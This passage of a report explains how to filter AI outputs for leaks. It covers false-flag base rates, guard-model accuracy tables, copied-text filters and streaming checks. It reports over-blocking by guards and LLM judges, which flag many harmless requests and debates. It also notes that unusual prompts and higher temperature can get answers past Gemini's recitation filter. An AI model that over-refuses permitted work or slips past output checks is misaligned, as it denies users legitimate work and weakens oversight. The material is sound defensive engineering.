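An accurate transcript includes any swearing by the patient, so a classifier that reads only the transcript can't tell whether an offensive word is a leak. A program can find out more by comparing the output with the input. For example, it can check whether a speech detector found a voice at that moment, or whether the source of a translation contains a similar insult. For answers based on supplied documents, Microsoft offers a groundedness check, which flags statements that the documents don't support.

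A judge model is more flexible because the developer can describe the product to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, accepts a written policy in its prompt. A translation company could tell it to flag anything that isn't a translation of the source sentence, including polite additions that a toxicity classifier would pass.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. A check catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, or 10,940 in total, so only about 9% of the flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

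cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of outputs that are bad, c is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. When leaks are rare, the result depends mainly on f. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the 9%, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

Blocking every flagged output would stop 950 leaks but also 9,990 good answers. That is worthwhile if a leak is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked answer. A toy company might accept the wrongly blocked answers, since the toy can change the subject when an answer is blocked, but a court transcription service probably couldn't.

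A similar problem occurs when models moderate social media. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on randomly chosen posts, of which human reviewers flagged 2.4%. Google's Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% with one set of examples in its prompt and 55.1% with another. Even if it caught every post the reviewers flagged, only about 9% of its flags would have been right with the first set and 4% with the second. Gemini 3.5 did much better, flagging under 6% of the posts in every setting.

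Published accuracy scores can hide the problem. *Exstill* (2026), which introduces two safety classifiers of its own, compared them with four public ones using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of flags that are right, and R is the share of bad outputs the check catches. On a scale of 0 to 100, the six classifiers had F1 scores between 68.1 and 83.7 on English answers, and between 60.1 and 82.5 on answers in five other languages. But F1 depends on the share of test outputs that are bad. The check in the example above would score 97 if half the outputs were bad, and 16 if one in a thousand were.

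### How often guard models block good text

A guard model is a classifier trained to judge whether a request or an answer is safe. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, tested several on 5,711 harmless and 3,063 harmful requests:

| Guard | Harmless requests judged correctly | Harmful requests judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.08% | 96.09% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.35% | 94.21% |
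| WildGuard | 91.67% | 89.06% |
| Granite Guardian | 92.07% | 89.06% |
| GuardAdvisor, the researchers' own | 95.08% | 85.95% |

Llama Guard 3, from Meta, caught the most harmful requests but also raised the most false alarms, wrongly flagging about 43% of the harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the last column would miss this. False alarms are probably much rarer in ordinary use, because about 70% of the harmless requests came from two collections made for testing safety classifiers.

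Training can make the trade-off worse. As Huang and colleagues trained GuardAdvisor on more labelled examples, it caught more harmful requests but wrongly flagged more harmless ones, and its average accuracy hardly changed. After this stage alone, it judged only 68.99% of harmless requests correctly. Further training by reinforcement learning, with new kinds of harmless request and a better balance of categories, raised this to 95.08%, but accuracy on harmful requests fell from 97.78% to 85.95%.

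Tests on real traffic are more useful to a company choosing a guard. *PGuard* (2026) describes guards that check text as a model writes it. On harmless text traffic, different versions blocked an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of requests and 2.32% to 2.80% of answers. At 2.32%, a guard would wrongly flag about 23,000 of the million outputs in the earlier example, so the 1% assumed there is optimistic for a general service. On traffic that included images, the same family of guards blocked only 0.07% to 0.18% of answers.

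A general model acting as judge can block much more harmless output than a dedicated guard. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested both on harmless debates in which AI agents worked on tasks such as mathematics, science and coding. The judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the debates, depending on the task, while the dedicated guard, Qwen3Guard, blocked none. Those rates may not carry over to other judges or instructions, and a guard that blocks nothing harmless may also miss real faults. Still, the result is a good reason to test a judge on ordinary output before letting it block anything.

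### Why a narrow task makes checking easier

Guards tend to make fewer mistakes when normal output is plain and predictable. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on school and competition mathematics, programming exercises, science questions and general instructions. The guard wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of them on average, and none of the mathematics or programming. A check with that false-alarm rate that caught 95% of the bad outputs would produce about 700 false flags across the million outputs, and 58% of all its flags would be correct.

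A guard with a low false-alarm rate can still miss important leaks. Llama Guard looks for unsafe content, so a mathematics tutor could drift into a harmless film review without triggering it. A developer can add simpler rules based on what the product should produce. A mathematics tutor has little reason to give out phone numbers, and a 30-second recording of ordinary speech shouldn't produce a 400-word transcript, so a program can flag either with few false alarms.

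The developer can set rules for flagging outputs by measuring normal output. Suppose 99.95% of a company's good translations are between half and twice as long as their sources. Flagging everything outside that range would produce only about 500 false alarms per million good translations. The rule would catch an added paragraph but miss a one-word insult, so the developer would need a second check for insults.

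Two checks can also run in sequence. If a second check ran only on the 10,940 flags in the earlier example, kept 90% of the correct ones and removed 95% of the false ones, it would leave 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 9% to 63%. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Two toxicity classifiers trained on similar data may both flag the same medical term, so comparing the output with the input would be a better second check.

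### Commercial filters for copied text

Several companies sell or include filters that compare a model's output with existing texts. They were built mainly to deal with copyright and licences, but they can also catch memorized text.

GitHub Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public code on GitHub. Depending on the settings, it either discards a match or shows it with a reference to the source and any licence it found. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The index doesn't include private code or code hosted elsewhere, and it may miss new code because GitHub refreshes it only every few months. GitHub notes that some Copilot products can only show references and can't block matches.

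A match doesn't prove that the model memorized a particular file. GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise, because the usual solution appears in many public projects. Such a match may matter little, but copying a distinctive function from one project could breach that project's licence.

Microsoft's protected-material detection has separate rules for different kinds of text:

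| Material | What the filter treats as harmful |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words, or a substantial part of the song |
| News | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar |
| Selected web content, meaning pages on webmd.com | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar |
| Recipes | 40 characters or more of anecdote or creative description, but not plain ingredients or basic steps |

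The rule on similar text could catch some of the near copies that pass an exact-match filter. But the text filter works only in English and reports whether it found protected material, not where the material came from. Its list of sources is also limited, so it would miss a private person's phone number or a page from an unlisted website, although Microsoft offers a separate filter for personal information. The version for code returns source addresses and licences, but its index stops at April 6, 2023.

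Google's Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models, can stop an answer with the reason "RECITATION". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains only that the output "may resemble certain data" and doesn't say how long a match must be. It advises developers to make the prompt as unusual as possible and raise the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. Following this advice may get an answer past the filter, but it can also introduce errors when the task is to copy text accurately.

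Developers have run into this when users supply the text themselves. In *finishReason*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, Daniel describes a legal assistant that summarizes users' own contracts, leases and court reports. The recitation block repeatedly cut off its answers, in one case after the model had written only 347 tokens in response to a prompt of about 255,000. *Encountering the finishReason* reports the same fault in a product meant to extract text from documents its developers had permission to use.

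These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they do show why a filter for copied text should take the input into account. If a user uploads a contract and asks for one of its clauses, an exact copy is the correct answer. A better filter would first discount passages that appear in the prompt, as Aerni and colleagues did when they measured copying, and then search for the remaining text.

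### A topic check at a scientific help desk

The RCSB Protein Data Bank, an American organization, helps run the world's archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Its staff received about 19,000 messages in 2025 from researchers submitting structures. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a public assistant that answers questions from such researchers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, using passages retrieved from the archive's documentation.

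Before the assistant searches the documentation, a short call to the same model classifies the message as on-topic or off-topic. This filter accepts greetings and questions about submitting structures, validation reports, data formats and methods in structural biology, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. Another instruction tells the model writing the answer to say when the retrieved passages aren't sufficient.

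Chithari and colleagues give no error rates for the topic check. The organization could estimate them by labeling a sample of real messages and counting how many the check wrongly accepts and how many it wrongly rejects. The sample would have to be fairly large. Even if the check accepted all of 300 legitimate questions, its false-rejection rate could still plausibly be 1%, because a check with that rate would accept all 300 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly reject up to 190 of 19,000 messages.

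The assistant also leaked internal staff jargon in some of its answers during internal testing. The developers rewrote the system prompt to list 11 kinds of forbidden content, including staff names and internal system identifiers. They report that this eliminated the problem. The jargon probably came from internal documents in the assistant's knowledge base, not from pretraining. A topic check would have passed those answers because they were about the right subject.

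### Leaks that follow harmless requests

The help desk's topic check examines the user's message, and Huang and colleagues also tested their guards on requests. Checking requests helps prevent leaks of out-of-scope knowledge, since an off-topic question often leads to an off-topic answer. *OffTopicEval* showed that many models answer such questions despite their instructions. Checking the request also avoids generating an answer that the product would have to block.

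Many leaks follow requests that show no sign of a problem, so a check on requests would miss them. Whisper outputs made-up sign-offs when the audio is silent, and Claude 3 Haiku copied over 1,000 characters of code in an ordinary tutorial about web servers. A researcher might ask the help desk about a file format and receive a stranger's email address in an otherwise correct answer. The question is harmless and on-topic, so only a check on the answer could catch the leak.

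Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 bad outputs in the earlier example followed suspicious requests. A request check that caught 95% of those would prevent 95 leaks and miss 905. Improving the check could prevent at most five more. A company that wants to stop accidental leaks should therefore spend most of its effort on checking outputs, even if it also checks requests.

### Checking text while it streams

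Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, which makes checking harder. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two settings. By default, the service checks each chunk of text before releasing it. With the asynchronous filter, users see each token immediately while the check runs, and a warning may arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text. The application then has to remove text that the user may already have read.

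A thousand characters is longer than most captions and toy replies, so a short answer could finish before the warning came. A talking toy can't take back words it has already spoken. Microsoft recommends the default setting for products such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster setting for uses such as internal development tools. For outputs of one or two sentences, waiting for the whole answer is simpler and takes the user little extra time.

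Checking text in small chunks can also cause mistakes, since an insult may be split across two chunks and a harmless quotation may look abusive without its introduction. The *PGuard* versions that kept track of earlier text blocked fewer harmless answers than the versions that didn't.

The added delay can be small. In tests by Huang and colleagues, their guard took less than 5% as long to run as the main model. When the guard flagged a request, the main model processed it again with the guard's advice. Total time rose by 2% to 3% when one request in 1,000 was harmful, and by 8% to 10% when one in ten was. These figures cover checks on requests, which can run while the main model starts its answer. A check on the complete output can't start until the model finishes.

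### What to do with blocked text

A filter may return nothing in place of the text it blocks. Google's API, for example, leaves the answer empty and gives a reason code. In Daniel's legal assistant, users saw only a generic error, and the software that read the response failed because a required field was missing. The product therefore needs its own replacement for blocked text, which should depend on the task. A toy can offer another subject, and a coding assistant can make no suggestion. A medical transcript should mark the gap so a doctor knows to listen to the recording.

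The product can also run the model again. This usually works for a rare leak in randomly sampled text, because a second leak is unlikely. It works badly when the input causes the leak, as silence does with Whisper. With greedy decoding, the model normally produces the same text again unless the software changes the input or bans the phrase.

Developers also have to decide what to do when the filter fails. If Microsoft's system is down or too slow, the answer goes through unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. A product for children should check for that message and withhold the answer, while a tool for professional programmers could reasonably show the answer with a warning.

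### Keeping logs and reviewing flags

To trace a leak, developers should also record the blocked text and the result of each check. Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering, so customers have to keep their own records. The protein help desk's user feedback log holds the question, the star rating, the number of sources cited, and the first 200 characters of the answer. A leak near the end of a long answer wouldn't appear in that log, although the assistant also saves complete answers in a separate database.

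Monitoring logs may contain the phone numbers and medical details that the filter is meant to protect. A company should limit who can read the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

Reviewing every flag may take too long. At 30 seconds each, the 10,940 flags in the earlier example would take one person about 91 hours. The company could let reliable rules block text automatically and send only uncertain cases to people. Reviewers also need enough information to judge a flag, such as the recording for a transcript or knowledge of both languages for a translation.

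Reviewing flagged outputs measures false alarms but not missed leaks. In the example, 50 bad outputs remain among the 989,060 that the check did not flag, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer would have to read about 59,000 of these, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding one. Running known leaks through the check and counting how many it catches is more efficient, as is sampling more heavily from inputs that often cause trouble, such as silent recordings and blank forms.
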